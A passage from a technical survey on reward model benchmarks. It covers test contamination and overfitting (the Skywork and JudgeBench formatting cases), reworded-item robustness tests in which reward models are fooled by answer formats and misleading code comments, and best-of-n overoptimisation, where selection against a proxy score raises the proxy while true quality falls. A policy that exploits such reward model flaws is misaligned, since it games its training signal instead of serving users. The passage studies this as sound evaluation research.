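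Developers have also tuned their models to RewardBench, which was the standard test for a long time. When a team tries many datasets and settings and keeps whatever scores best, some of the gain will be specific to that test. For example, Skywork's 8B v0.2 model beats FsfairX, a reward model built on Llama 3 8B, by 8.4 points on RewardBench and 8.9 on RewardBench 2, but trails it by 0.9 on PPE Preference and 3.6 on RMB.

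Malik and colleagues suspect tuning too. They found that scores on the two RewardBench versions were less closely correlated for other teams' models than for their own, which they had not tuned to the new test. Tuning and real differences in what the tests measure probably both weaken the correlation, and their effects are hard to separate. Whichever matters more, a gain on RewardBench is good evidence of a gain on similar tests but weak evidence of broader improvement.

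### Scores in 2026

RewardBench no longer separates the best models. The main 8B Skywork-Reward-V2 model scored 96.4 on it, and the experimental version scored 97.8. The experimental version also scored 96.0 on RM-Bench, where most earlier scalar models scored around 70.

RewardBench 2 leaves more room for improvement. A Stanford database of benchmark results has records for 188 models and classes the test as not saturated. The database lists 1,824 items rather than the original paper's 1,865, so its scores may not match the leaderboard exactly. Instruction following is the hardest part, and even the experimental Skywork model scores only 67.8 on it.

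The broadest recent comparison is in *Skill-RM* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, June 2026), which collects published scores and adds new runs. The table shows a selection of these scores, plus those of the experimental Skywork model from its developers' report.

| Model | Kind | RewardBench 2 | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF-ORM 70B | Scalar | 76.5 | 75.4 | 70.2 |
| Skywork-V2 8B (Qwen) | Scalar | 78.2 | 82.6 | 73.4 |
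| Skywork-V2 8B (Llama) | Scalar | 84.1 | 92.8 | 80.0 |
| Skywork-V2 8B (Llama), experimental | Scalar | 86.5 | 96.0 | 83.4 |
| RM-R1 32B | Generative reward model | 71.0 | 83.9 | 56.1 |
| RRM 32B | Generative reward model | 70.1 | 85.4 | 76.0 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | General model as judge | 81.1 | 89.8 | 80.8 |
| Skill-RM with Qwen3.5-27B | Judge with instructions and tools | 85.0 | 91.5 | 82.1 |

Skill-RM is a language model with a folder of rubrics, checklists and tools. It selects the ones relevant to each prompt, gathers evidence and then gives a verdict. Its average over the three tests is 86.2, against 85.6 for the main Skywork model, a lead well within the noise. The Skywork model, an 8B model from July 2025 that reads each response once, therefore does about as well on these tests as Skill-RM, which is built on a 27B model from 2026 and uses much more compute.

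### Scalar and generative models on the same tests

The table doesn't isolate the effect of written reasoning, because the models differ in size, training data and age. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Fast-Slow Thinking RM*, came closer by training one model to judge in two ways. In fast mode, it reads both responses and immediately outputs A or B, after training with a Bradley-Terry loss. In slow mode, it reasons in writing before it decides. With Qwen3 8B as the base model, the results were:

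| Model | RewardBench | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast mode | 87.5 | 80.3 | 65.1 | 77.6 |
| Slow mode | 91.9 | 88.2 | 72.4 | 84.2 |
| Skywork-V2 8B (Qwen) | 93.7 | 82.6 | 73.4 | 83.2 |

Reasoning added between 4 and 8 points on each test, though some of this gain may come from the slow mode's additional reinforcement learning. The fast mode isn't quite a standard reward model, because it sees the two responses together. The Skywork model starts from the same family and size, doesn't reason, and does about as well as the slow mode on average. But it learned from 26 million curated pairs, while Wu and colleagues used 20,000 examples. More and better preference data can apparently make up for a lack of reasoning on these benchmarks.

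Reasoning adds hundreds of tokens to each judgment. Wu and colleagues also tried a hybrid that reasons only when the fast answer looks uncertain. It was as accurate as reasoning every time and used 22.5 percent fewer tokens.

The models have different strengths that their average scores don't show. On RewardBench 2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model that reasons before answering, scored 89.8 in mathematics, compared with 77.6 for the main Skywork model. In the focus domain, Gemini scored 80.5 and Skywork's model scored 98.4. The split on JudgeBench is similar. A judge using o3-mini at its highest reasoning effort got all 42 coding pairs right, while Skywork's model got 33. On the 154 knowledge questions, Skywork's model got 118 right and the judge got 104. Working through a problem helps a judge find the wrong step in a solution but is less useful for recalling a fact.

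**Differences in scoring rules.** A reward model scores each response separately, so their order can't affect the result. A generative judge that reads both may favour whichever comes first. Chen and colleagues therefore ran their judges on each JudgeBench pair twice, swapping the order, and gave credit only if correct verdicts outnumbered wrong ones. Under this rule, a judge that picks at random each time gets about 25 percent and one that always picks the first response gets zero, while a reward model that guesses gets 50 percent.

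Another difficulty with judges that rate responses from 1 to 10 is that they often give several the same rating. Malik and colleagues award partial credit for such ties, so a judge that gives all four responses a 7 gets a quarter of a point. Chen and colleagues count a tie as a failure on RM-Bench. Malik and colleagues also tried two prompts for each judge and reported the better result, which favours the judges slightly.

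Scores for the same model can differ between papers even when no generative judge is involved. Liu, Zeng and colleagues report an RM-Bench score of 64.7 for Skywork's 8B v0.2 model, while Wu and colleagues report 72.1. Neither paper explains the gap, which is larger than most differences that papers present as progress. Comparisons within one paper are safer, provided its team ran all the models itself.

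Chen and colleagues also report results on IF-RewardBench, a 2026 benchmark in which a judge ranks responses by how well they follow detailed instructions. The score is a Kendall correlation, which is 1 if the judge's ranking matches the correct one and around 0 if the two are unrelated. The main Skywork model averaged 0.13, Qwen3.5-27B 0.41 and Skill-RM 0.52. These three models scored within a few points of each other on the older benchmarks.

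The gap may come from the task, since checking a list of explicit requirements suits a model that can go through them one at a time, and instruction following was already the Skywork model's weakest domain on RewardBench 2. The older tests may also overstate a reward model's quality if its developers could measure their progress against them. Writing out a judgment isn't enough to close the gap. RM-R1 and RRM, the two generative reward models in the comparison, averaged 0.05 and 0.07, below the Skywork model, while the strongest results all came from recent general-purpose models.

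## Leaked test data and tests that alter the items

Anyone can download the older reward model benchmarks, including the labels that show which response is right. Researchers need this access to check one another's results, but it also allows test items to end up in a reward model's training data, by accident or on purpose. A high score may then reflect familiarity with the test more than skill at judging new responses.

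### How a test gets into the training data

*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists the usual ways benchmark test items get into a language model's training data. Web crawlers copy the benchmark's files, as well as blog posts and worked solutions that repeat its questions. Fine-tuning datasets include close imitations of the questions. Some developers deliberately train on the test items to raise their leaderboard scores.

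Leaked test data can raise scores by a large amount. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 10,000 clean examples plus three copies of six mathematics and science tests. The model averaged 53.3 percent on those tests, compared with 42.5 percent when trained on 15,000 clean examples instead.

How much a leak distorts a reward model's benchmark score depends on which part of the test item leaked. If the training data contains the prompt, both responses and the label, the model can memorise which response is preferred. If it contains only the prompt, with different responses, the model learns something about good answers to that question. This should help with a mathematics problem that has one right answer, but much less with an item that depends on detecting a flaw in a particular response.

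Prompts are the easiest part of a benchmark to leak, because benchmark and training set developers often take them from the same places. Malik and colleagues compare nine reward model benchmarks and list only two, their own and PPE Preference, as using unseen prompts.

Test data can also leak through the base model. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that, across 20 benchmarks, some public base models can reproduce complete test questions and reference answers that were not in their input. A reward model built on one of these may already have some answers memorized, even if its preference data contains no test items.

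The standard defence against leaked test data is to search for shared n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. With n set to 13, for example, a developer deletes any training prompt that shares 13 consecutive words with a test prompt. This catches copies but not paraphrases, and a language model can easily paraphrase an entire benchmark. A smaller n catches more, but it also flags ordinary phrases.

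A score can be inflated even when no test item leaks. Suppose a team tries 20 equally good data mixes whose scores vary by chance, with a standard deviation of 1 point. The best of the 20 will score almost 2 points above the average, and a search for copied text won't detect the inflation. *Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng et al., 2024) reports that further data filtering raised the RewardBench score of Skywork AI's 27B model from 93.8 to 96.8. Skywork AI held back the improved model, partly because the team couldn't tell whether the gain was real or a result of overfitting.

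### Skywork's first dataset and RewardBench

About a third of Skywork's first preference set, now called version 0.1, came from the Magpie Ultra dataset. To make a Magpie dataset, researchers give a language model only the opening of a chat template, and the model fills in a plausible user request. Because a model generates the prompts, they seem unlikely to match those in a test.

In *MagPie RewardBench Contamination*, Nathan Lambert compared the Magpie prompts with RewardBench, a benchmark whose development he had led, and found many matches. One prompt that appeared in both proposes a game like "20 Questions" about the user's personality. Lambert suspected that Meta had trained Llama 3.1 405B, the model that wrote the Magpie prompts, on some of the same text. The overlap could have arisen without training on test files, because some RewardBench prompts came from popular training sets such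 as Alpaca.

673 RewardBench prompts, or 23 percent, shared a run of at least seven words with a Skywork training prompt. Of these, 530 were mathematics or code prompts. There are about 50 code matches in each of six programming languages, so they probably come from the same 50 or so problems.

Skywork removed the matching pairs from the Magpie Ultra portion and released the result as version 0.2. This cut the number of overlapping training prompts by 92 percent, from 5,402 to 445. But the remaining ones, spread across other sources, still matched 460 RewardBench prompts, only 32 percent fewer than before.

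Skywork then retrained both of its reward models, with these results on RewardBench:

| Model and data | Overall | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, version 0.1 | 92.5 | 95.8 | 87.3 | 90.6 | 96.2 |
| 8B, version 0.2 | 93.1 | 94.7 | 88.4 | 92.7 | 96.7 |
| 27B, version 0.1 | 93.8 | 95.8 | 91.4 | 92.0 | 96.1 |
| 27B, version 0.2 | 94.3 | 96.1 | 89.9 | 93.0 | 98.1 |

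Both overall scores went up slightly, and the score for Reasoning, the category with most of the matches, also rose. Removing the remaining matches made almost no further difference. Gains of half a point are within the normal variation between training runs, so the experiment gives no evidence that the overlap had inflated the scores. This is probably because only the prompts overlapped. Llama generated the Magpie responses, and another reward model, ArmoRM, was used to choose the preferred ones. Skywork's own guess was that many of the removed pairs had trained the model toward preferences that conflicted with RewardBench's.

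The same script also found matches for 800 RewardBench prompts in Preference 700K, which was used to train ArmoRM, and for 381 in Nectar, which UC Berkeley used to train Starling.

### The JudgeBench formatting test

The Skywork-Reward-V2 models came out in July 2025 without their training data. Zhilin Wang (2025), in *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead*, found the results hard to believe. The experimental 8B version, trained on all 40 million pairs, beat every other model on nearly every benchmark, even though scores on those benchmarks correlate only weakly. It also scored about the same as a leading reasoning model on JudgeBench, whose questions seem to require step-by-step work.

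Since Wang couldn't search the data, he looked for signs of overfitting in the model's behaviour. JudgeBench's 154 knowledge questions come from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, but JudgeBench adds an instruction to "duplicate that letter five times in a single string", so a response that chooses K should end with KKKKK. The instruction makes answers easier for a program to read and doesn't affect which answer is right. Wang deleted the instruction from the prompts and the repeated letters from the responses, then scored five Skywork models again.

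| Reward model | Original score | After the edit | Drop in points | Approximate items lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V2 Llama 8B, experimental (40M) | 80.5 | 66.9 | 13.6 | 21 |
| V2 Llama 8B | 74.7 | 70.1 | 4.6 | 7 |
| V2 Qwen3 8B | 69.5 | 63.6 | 5.9 | 9 |
| Llama 8B v0.1 | 58.5 | 53.0 | 5.5 | 8 |
| Llama 8B v0.2 | 59.7 | 53.9 | 5.8 | 9 |

Skywork had assembled the training data for the two oldest models by September 2024, before JudgeBench came out, but both models still lost more than 5 points. So the edit itself seems to make the questions harder, perhaps because the repeated letter makes an answer's conclusion easier to find. The experimental model lost about 8 points more, and only that additional loss needs another explanation.

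With 154 questions, some of that could be chance. The experimental model had a net loss 14 questions larger than the main Llama model, which has the same base and was trained on a subset of the same data. This difference is about 2.8 standard errors if neither model gained any questions after the edit, but only about 1.7 if each gained ten and lost ten more. Wang reports only the totals, so the evidence is suggestive but not strong.

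The test also can't show how the model came to depend on the template. The deleted instruction is 15 words long, and Skywork had removed training examples that shared 13 consecutive words with a benchmark prompt, so if that filter worked as described, no training prompt contained the exact sentence. The model may have learned from reworded copies, the filter may have missed some data, or the extra 14 million pairs may have made the model more fragile. Wang calls the test imperfect and describes the model as possibly, but not definitively, trained on benchmark data. Wang is also the lead author of HelpSteer2 and works on reward models that compete with Skywork's, though anyone can repeat the test with the public weights.

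Wang also suggested that part of the leak came through the base model, since the Llama version scored 6.4 points higher on average than the Qwen3 version trained on the same data. But Llama 3.1 came out in July 2024, before JudgeBench and RM-Bench, so it could have learned only their underlying questions, not the finished pairs. Skywork later reported an average of 82.8 for a version built on Google's Gemma 2 9B. This is closer to the Llama version's 85.8 than to the Qwen3 version's 79.3, so the advantage isn't unique to Llama.

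### Skywork's evidence

Liu, Zeng and colleagues describe two checks on the V2 data. They first applied the 13-word filter to the prompts of every benchmark in their evaluation. About 23 percent of the examples it flagged were false alarms. They later searched for runs of 5 to 13 words in the prompts and both responses, and used a language model to separate real leaks from common phrases. They report no real leaks from this second search, which would probably catch a lightly edited copy but could miss a thorough paraphrase.

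Skywork also reports results on new material. On the private test set, the 1.7B and 4B Qwen versions matched 71 and 76 percent of human judgments and the main 8B model matched 81 percent, the same order as on the public benchmarks. In reinforcement learning, policies trained with V2 models also outscored those trained with Skywork's 2024 models. Skywork ran these tests itself, but a leaked benchmark wouldn't explain either result.

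RewardBench 2 had little opportunity to leak, because it came out only a month before the V2 models and consists mostly of unpublished prompts. The main Llama model leads the best pre-V2 scalar model by about 7 points on this benchmark. On RM-Bench, which had been public since October 2024, its lead over the best earlier scalar model was 17 points. The two tests measure different things, so the larger lead doesn't prove a leak, but the smaller one is a safer estimate of the improvement.

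None of this evidence rules out leaked test data for the experimental model. Skywork left that model out of both the human agreement test and the reinforcement learning runs, and it is the only one of the five that stood out in Wang's test. The main Llama model had the smallest drop.

### Rewording RewardBench

Wang made one edit to one part of a benchmark. Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, made 28 kinds of edits to RewardBench items, all intended to leave the better response better. They tested seven scalar reward models and three generative ones. The edits fall into three groups:

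- **Fixed templates.** Examples include putting ten quotation marks around the text, adding a meaningless phrase such as "and true is true" five times, or writing the prompt in a simple cipher.
- **Everyday noise.** Some of these edits add typing errors or replace letters with identical-looking ones from another alphabet. Others have a language model paraphrase the text, or translate it into Spanish and back five times.
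- **Edits for one subject.** These include shortening the variable names in a program, changing the format of a mathematical answer, and adding a jailbreak to a harmful request.

The table gives the accuracy, in percent, of four of the models before and after five of the edits. Skywork-Critic is a generative reward model.

| Edit | Skywork 8B v0.2 | URM 8B | InternLM2 20B | Skywork-Critic 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
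| Typing errors from neighbouring keys | 91 to 87 | 85 to 84 | 88 to 82 | 92 to 90 |
| Paraphrase | 91 to 75 | 85 to 73 | 88 to 80 | 92 to 82 |
| Lookalike letters | 90 to 59 | 84 to 60 | 88 to 53 | 92 to 59 |
| Swapped answer format in mathematics | 95 to 73 | 98 to 91 | 94 to 95 | 97 to 83 |
| Misleading comments in code | 93 to 22 | 86 to 15 | 96 to 56 | 99 to 42 |

In every mathematics pair in RewardBench, the right response puts its final answer in a box and the wrong one puts it under a heading. A reward model can therefore score well by rating boxed answers higher, even if it can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. When Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues swapped the formats, Skywork's model lost 22 points, while InternLM2 was unaffected.

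For the misleading comments, they wrote "bad" after every line of the correct program and "good" after every line of the wrong one. Most of the models then preferred the wrong program. Writing "bad" in both programs left the Skywork model's accuracy at 93 percent, so the contrast between the labels misled it rather than the mere presence of comments.

The drops don't show that RewardBench leaked. A reward model trained without any benchmark data might do just as badly on reworded items, and the experiment didn't test new items edited in the same way for comparison. Errors in the paraphrases may also explain some of the loss, since Llama 3 70B wrote them and the team checked only a small number by hand.

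Two of the scalar models also scored far below their published results on the unedited items. QRM's 8B model, for example, scored 71 percent, against 93 on the leaderboard. The team averages the categories differently, but that can't explain such a large gap, so the results for those two models may reflect a problem with the set-up. The wider pattern doesn't depend on them. The scalar model that ranked first on the original items lost first place after 18 of the 28 edits.

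*Reward Auditor* (2025) applied its own edits to RewardBench and RM-Bench. The same reward models had more problems, and more severe ones, on RewardBench's chat items than on RM-Bench's. How fragile a model looks can therefore depend on which items a researcher edits.

**Training on paraphrases.** Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues also tried to make reward models less sensitive to wording. For each response $y$ in the training data, they generated a paraphrase $\tilde{y}$ and added a penalty for scoring the two differently:

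$$\big(r(x,y) - s\big)^2 + \alpha\,\big(r(x,y) - r(x,\tilde{y})\big)^2$$

Here $s$ is the human rating and $\alpha$, usually set to 10, controls the penalty's strength. The first term is ordinary regression because they trained on HelpSteer2's ratings, but a developer could add the same penalty to the Bradley-Terry loss. The table compares the accuracy of models trained with and without the penalty.

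| RewardBench category | Original items, standard | Original items, with penalty | Edited items, standard | Edited items, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6 | 90.5 | 78.3 | 82.6 |
| Chat Hard | 70.6 | 66.4 | 54.1 | 57.7 |
| Safety | 84.6 | 78.9 | 75.3 | 73.1 |
| Reasoning | 86.6 | 84.9 | 65.9 | 69.1 |

The penalty roughly halves the drop in accuracy for the two chat categories, but partly because accuracy on the unedited items is lower to begin with. Accuracy on the edited items rises by 3 to 4 points in three categories and falls by 2 in safety. The gains extend to edits that don't resemble paraphrases. Adding the paraphrases as extra training examples helps less than the penalty.

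When each reward model picked the best of 64 responses, Llama 3 70B, used as the judge, preferred the picks of the model trained with the penalty in up to 59 percent of comparisons. Llama 3 70B had also written the paraphrases, so human raters might see a smaller difference. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) later used reWordBench to test a different training method, Crome, on reward models built from Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5.

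### What the proposed cures would catch

**Labels for open data.** Wang wants leaderboards to mark every model as open-source, open-weight or closed. RewardBench already flagged models known to have trained on Skywork's first dataset, but it could do so only because Skywork had published the data. Such flags give developers a reason to keep their data private. Wang compares this to the economist George Akerlof's market for lemons, in which buyers can't judge quality and honest sellers leave. Labels would show readers which scores outsiders can investigate, though they wouldn't detect leaks themselves. Anyone can search open data for copied items, and for paraphrases if they compare meaning as well as wording.

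If organisers keep the test items private, developers can't copy or paraphrase them. This works especially well for open-weight reward models because the organisers can run the weights on their own machines, whereas they would have to send the items to a judge available only as an online service. Organisers also need to limit submissions, since developers could still submit many versions and keep the best. The drawback of private sets is that outsiders can't check them for wrong labels or for giveaways like RewardBench's boxed answers.

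New prompts protect against every kind of leak in models trained before the test came out, but this protection weakens once the prompts are public. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* notes that edited versions of RewardBench can enter training data just as the original did. RewardBench 2 has the same weakness for models trained after June 2025. Its developers also checked its prompts against 20 common language model tests and found no overlap, which makes it a more credible predictor of scores on those tests. The survey also lists hidden marker strings and encryption, which help honest developers keep test files out of their data but won't stop someone who wants to train on them.

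Wang's most expensive proposal is to train the same language model with each reward model, using a standard training run, and compare the results. This would expose an inflated score whatever its cause, including data selection, because memorised test answers don't help a reward model judge new responses.

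## Best-of-n experiments

Best-of-n sampling is the simplest test of whether benchmark scores predict usefulness, because the policy doesn't change. A researcher can generate the responses once, score them with a hundred reward models, and compare the responses that each model scores highest.

### How far selection moves the policy

Showing only the top response has the same effect as using a new policy that favours high-scoring responses. The shift from the old policy, measured by KL divergence, has a simple formula. Convert each response's score to its percentile $u$ among all the policy's responses to that prompt, so that a single sample is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 1. All $n$ samples fall below $u$ with probability $u^n$, so the top one has density $nu^{n-1}$, and

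$$\text{KL} = \int_0^1 nu^{n-1}\log\left(nu^{n-1}\right)du = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

At $n = 16$ this is about 1.84 nats, the unit based on natural logarithms. The values in the last column of the table are based on the assumption that response quality is normally distributed.

| $n$ | KL in nats | Chance that the pick outscores a fresh sample | Average quality gain with a perfect scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
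| 4 | 0.64 | 80% | 1.03 standard deviations |
| 16 | 1.84 | 94% | 1.77 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 98% | 2.34 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 99.9% | 3.24 |

The formula contains nothing about the reward model. A program that ranked responses alphabetically would move the policy just as far without improving it.

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that the formula, which many papers treat as exact, is only an upper bound. Its counterexample is a policy with two equally likely responses. Whatever the value of $n$, selection can at most make the preferred response certain, which is a shift of $\log 2$, or 0.69 nats. The formula gives 1.84 nats at $n = 16$ and keeps growing as $n$ increases.

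The formula's error is at most $2n(n-1)\delta$, where $\delta$ is the probability of the policy's most likely response. If no response has a probability above one in a million, the error at $n = 16$ is below 0.0005 nats. The formula is therefore nearly exact for essays and long explanations, where the policy almost never produces the same text twice, but it can be far off for one-word answers.

### Why the top score is partly error

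Suppose a reward model's score is the true quality plus an independent error, and both follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of 16 scores will be about 2.5 above the average. Only half of that excess is quality, because a large positive error can also put a response first. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the general rule that the excess divides between quality and error in proportion to their variances.

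In this example, the reward model ranks a random pair of responses correctly 75 percent of the time, and its picks gain 1.25 standard deviations of quality, 71 percent of what a perfect scorer would gain. With smaller or larger errors, the same assumptions link accuracy to the share of the possible gain:

| Accuracy on random pairs | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|
| 60% | 31% |
| 70% | 59% |
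| 80% | 81% |
| 90% | 95% |

These shares are the same for every $n$, so with errors of this kind a larger $n$ always helps, though with diminishing returns. The accuracy in the table is for pairs of responses that the policy wrote to the same prompt. A benchmark with easier pairs would overstate this accuracy.

### The study of 113 reward models

Malik and colleagues ran the largest test of whether benchmark scores predict best-of-n results. They generated 16 responses per prompt with Tulu 3 8B SFT, a version of Tulu whose only post-training was supervised fine-tuning. The prompts came from seven standard tests: GSM8K and MATH for mathematics, HumanEval+ for code, BIG-Bench Hard for reasoning, PopQA for facts, IFEval for precise instructions, and AlpacaEval 2 for general requests. For each prompt, the team took the response that each of 113 reward models scored highest and graded it as if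 it were Tulu's only answer.

Reward models' average scores on RewardBench 2 had a correlation of 0.87 with their average scores on the seven tasks. Of the benchmark's domains, factuality correlated most strongly with task performance, perhaps because a false statement can spoil an answer on almost any subject. Scores in the mathematics domain predicted performance on the mathematics and coding tasks especially well. Focus and Ties correlated more weakly with task performance, and Malik and colleagues point out that none of the seven tasks directly tests those skills.

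IFEval and PopQA were the hardest tasks to predict. Results on these two also correlated relatively weakly with results on the other tasks, so the difficulty isn't specific to the benchmark. A reward model that is good at picking correct proofs may not be especially good at noticing that a response broke a formatting rule or named the wrong author.

**Bad models raise the correlation.** As with the correlations between benchmarks, part of the 0.87 probably comes from the wide range of models tested. Malik and colleagues published individual results for 17 of the 113, including the three bad controls. The correlation for all 17 is 0.91. One control, which scored slightly below chance on the benchmark, reached an average of 39.7 on the seven tasks, and the one trained on reversed labels reached 20.8. The other 14 reached between 48.0 and 56.4. For these 14, the correlation falls to 0.65. The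 same published results allow a comparison with other benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Correlation with best-of-16 results, 14 usable reward models |
|---|---|
| PPE Preference | 0.88 |
| PPE Correctness | 0.85 |
| RM-Bench | 0.81 |
| RewardBench 2 | 0.65 |
| RewardBench | 0.43 |

These figures are rough because they come from only 14 models. The 95 percent interval for RewardBench 2 runs from about 0.2 to 0.9, so the benchmarks could easily rank in a different order with another set of models.

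Much of RewardBench 2's shortfall comes from two reward models trained only on the Skywork mix, and leaving them out raises the correlation to 0.86. They scored about 66 and 67 on the benchmark, but the responses they picked averaged only 49.2 and 50.0 on the seven tasks. A model trained from the same starting point on the Tulu mix scored 60.0 on the benchmark and 53.6 on the tasks. The Skywork mix's strengths are safety and focus, which make up a third of the benchmark average but hardly matter on these tasks. For a developer whose application resembles the seven tasks, the factuality and mathematics scores are probably a better guide than the average.

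Malik and colleagues also tried generating the responses with stronger models (the finished Tulu 3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct), but dropped them because too many of the 16 responses were correct. A prompt can separate good reward models from bad ones only if it has both correct and incorrect responses, because otherwise every reward model gets the same result. With the stronger generators, results on different tasks also stopped correlating with one another.

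This was a reasonable way to get a measurable signal, but the 0.87 comes from selecting among responses from a weak 8B model. A stronger policy leaves less to gain from selection on the same tasks, and its remaining mistakes may be harder to spot. On harder tasks it would again give both right and wrong answers, but the study doesn't test whether the benchmark would predict results in that setting.

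### Other tests of benchmark scores

Liu, Yao and colleagues checked RM-Bench in a similar way, using Tulu 2 13B as the policy and tests of code and mathematics. They measured how much selecting responses with a reward model improved on greedy decoding, in which the policy always picks the most likely next token. Greedy decoding is a useful baseline because it requires generating only one response. Reward models with higher RM-Bench scores brought larger improvements on both tests. The team shows this trend in a chart but gives no correlation coefficient, so the result supports a general link between benchmark scores and best-of-n performance but can't be compared with the 0.87.

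PPE Correctness lets researchers plot how the quality of a reward model's picks changes as $n$ grows to 32. Liu, Zeng and colleagues report strong best-of-n scaling for the Skywork-Reward-V2 models. At $n = 32$, however, the shift from the policy is only 2.5 nats, so a curve that is still rising at that point does not show what happens with hundreds of samples.

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) ran a more controlled experiment in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*. They trained ten reward models from Llama 3 8B Instruct, reversing a different share of the training labels for each. They then treated each model in turn as the true standard of quality and the other nine as imperfect substitutes, which made 90 pairings. For each pairing, they measured the substitute's accuracy on RewardBench and the share of the possible best-of-n gain that it achieved.

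The correlation between accuracy and this share was 0.75, but substitutes with similar accuracy could achieve quite different gains. The ten models differed only in label noise, so checkpoints with different base models and data could vary even more. For mathematics prompts, the gain had a rank correlation of 0.61 with mathematics accuracy and at most 0.34 with accuracy in any other category. Code accuracy was likewise the best predictor for code prompts. For chat and safety prompts, the best predictor was accuracy on RewardBench's harder chat items, so matching the benchmark category to the prompts matters most in technical areas.

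Wen and colleagues found that tests with more responses per prompt predicted results better, even when the total number of responses or the labelling budget stayed the same. This finding supports formats like RewardBench 2's four-way questions. Using responses from the policy itself was not consistently better than using RewardBench's original responses.

### Overoptimisation curves

None of these experiments shows how large $n$ can get before selection starts to do harm. Gao and colleagues tried to measure this at OpenAI in 2022. Collecting human judgments at every level of optimisation would have cost too much, so they used the 6-billion-parameter InstructGPT reward model in place of people. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always preferring the one it scored higher. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these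 pairs. They then used the proxy's score to select responses or to train the model that wrote them, and scored the results with the gold model.

As optimisation increased, the proxy score kept rising while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. With $d = \sqrt{\text{KL}}$ as the distance from the original policy, the gold score followed these curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

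The second curve is for reinforcement learning with PPO. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. Roughly, $\alpha$ sets how fast quality improves at first, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the proxy's failures then reduce it. The team chose the best-of-n curve using results up to $n = 1{,}000$, then tested it on an experiment up to $n = 60{,}000$, or about 10 nats. The curve fitted the new results well, which is stronger evidence than a good fit to the data used to choose it.

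The best-of-n curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence, and returns to zero at twice that distance. If the peak for some proxy were at 6 nats, or $n \approx 1{,}100$, quality would fall back to its starting level at 24 nats, which would take about 70 billion samples. Best-of-16 would already have 80 percent of the peak gain. Since KL grows only with the logarithm of $n$, a developer would need an enormous number of extra samples before the harm cancelled the benefit, but reinforcement learning has no such built-in limit.

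Independent, normally distributed errors can't produce the fall, because with such errors more selection always helps on average. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to responses unlike those in the proxy's training data, which heavy selection picks more often. For example, if longer answers were always better in training, a reward model may keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping.

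Larger proxies and proxies trained on more data withstood optimization better, though those trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL, although the larger one gained less from optimization.

If these trends continue, an 8B checkpoint trained on millions of pairs should allow a larger $n$ than any of the proxies before quality starts to fall. But the gold model was also a reward model of the same general design, so it may make mistakes similar to the proxies'. Human judges don't share those mistakes, so quality as judged by people could peak at a smaller $n$. Gao and colleagues also note that their setup leaves out any mismatch between what labellers choose and what people actually want.

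### How much selection the training data can support

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how their constants depend on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. In their model, the quality of responses is normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the average gain can't exceed

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

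where $K$ is the KL divergence, $M$ is the number of comparisons in the training data, and $p$ is the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The first limit applies even to a perfect reward model. At 1.84 nats it is 1.92 standard deviations, just above the 1.77 that a perfect scorer gains at $n = 16$. The second limit reflects how few of the relevant responses the comparisons covered. Once $K$ passes it, further selection can't raise the maximum possible gain. For best-of-n, this means that the useful number of samples grows roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons.

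They tested the rule with a 70B NVIDIA reward model as the gold standard and proxies of 0.6B to 4B parameters. For each amount of training data $M$, from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, they found the best gold score at any $n$ up to 8,192. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2 percent of the variation in these peaks and one based on $\log M$ explained 99.0 percent, so the exact form is uncertain. Curves proportional to $\sqrt{M}$ or $M$ fitted far worse. Both better-fitting curves imply steeply diminishing returns, since each tenfold increase in data adds about as much as the previous one or slightly less.

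The experiment increased the data by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so the smallest training set covered only two prompts. Some of the improvement may have come from the greater variety of prompts. A public dataset with one or two comparisons per prompt could behave differently. The formula can't be used to choose a safe $n$ for a released checkpoint because $p$ is unknown. It gives an upper bound on the gain but doesn't predict how far quality falls after the peak.

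*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) shows that the problem can be worse for individual prompts. With an imperfect reward model, the quality lost relative to a good policy can grow as $n$ increases, and in practice it may be impossible to know at what $n$ this begins for a given prompt. The average curve can therefore still be rising when selection is already making responses to some prompts worse.

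### Choosing a checkpoint and a value of n

A benchmark score is good evidence for ruling out weak checkpoints for best-of-n, and moderately good evidence for choosing among strong ones when $n$ is around 16 and the tasks resemble those tested. Scores on fixed test sets can't be used to set $n$, because those sets don't include the extreme responses that appear when $n$ is large.

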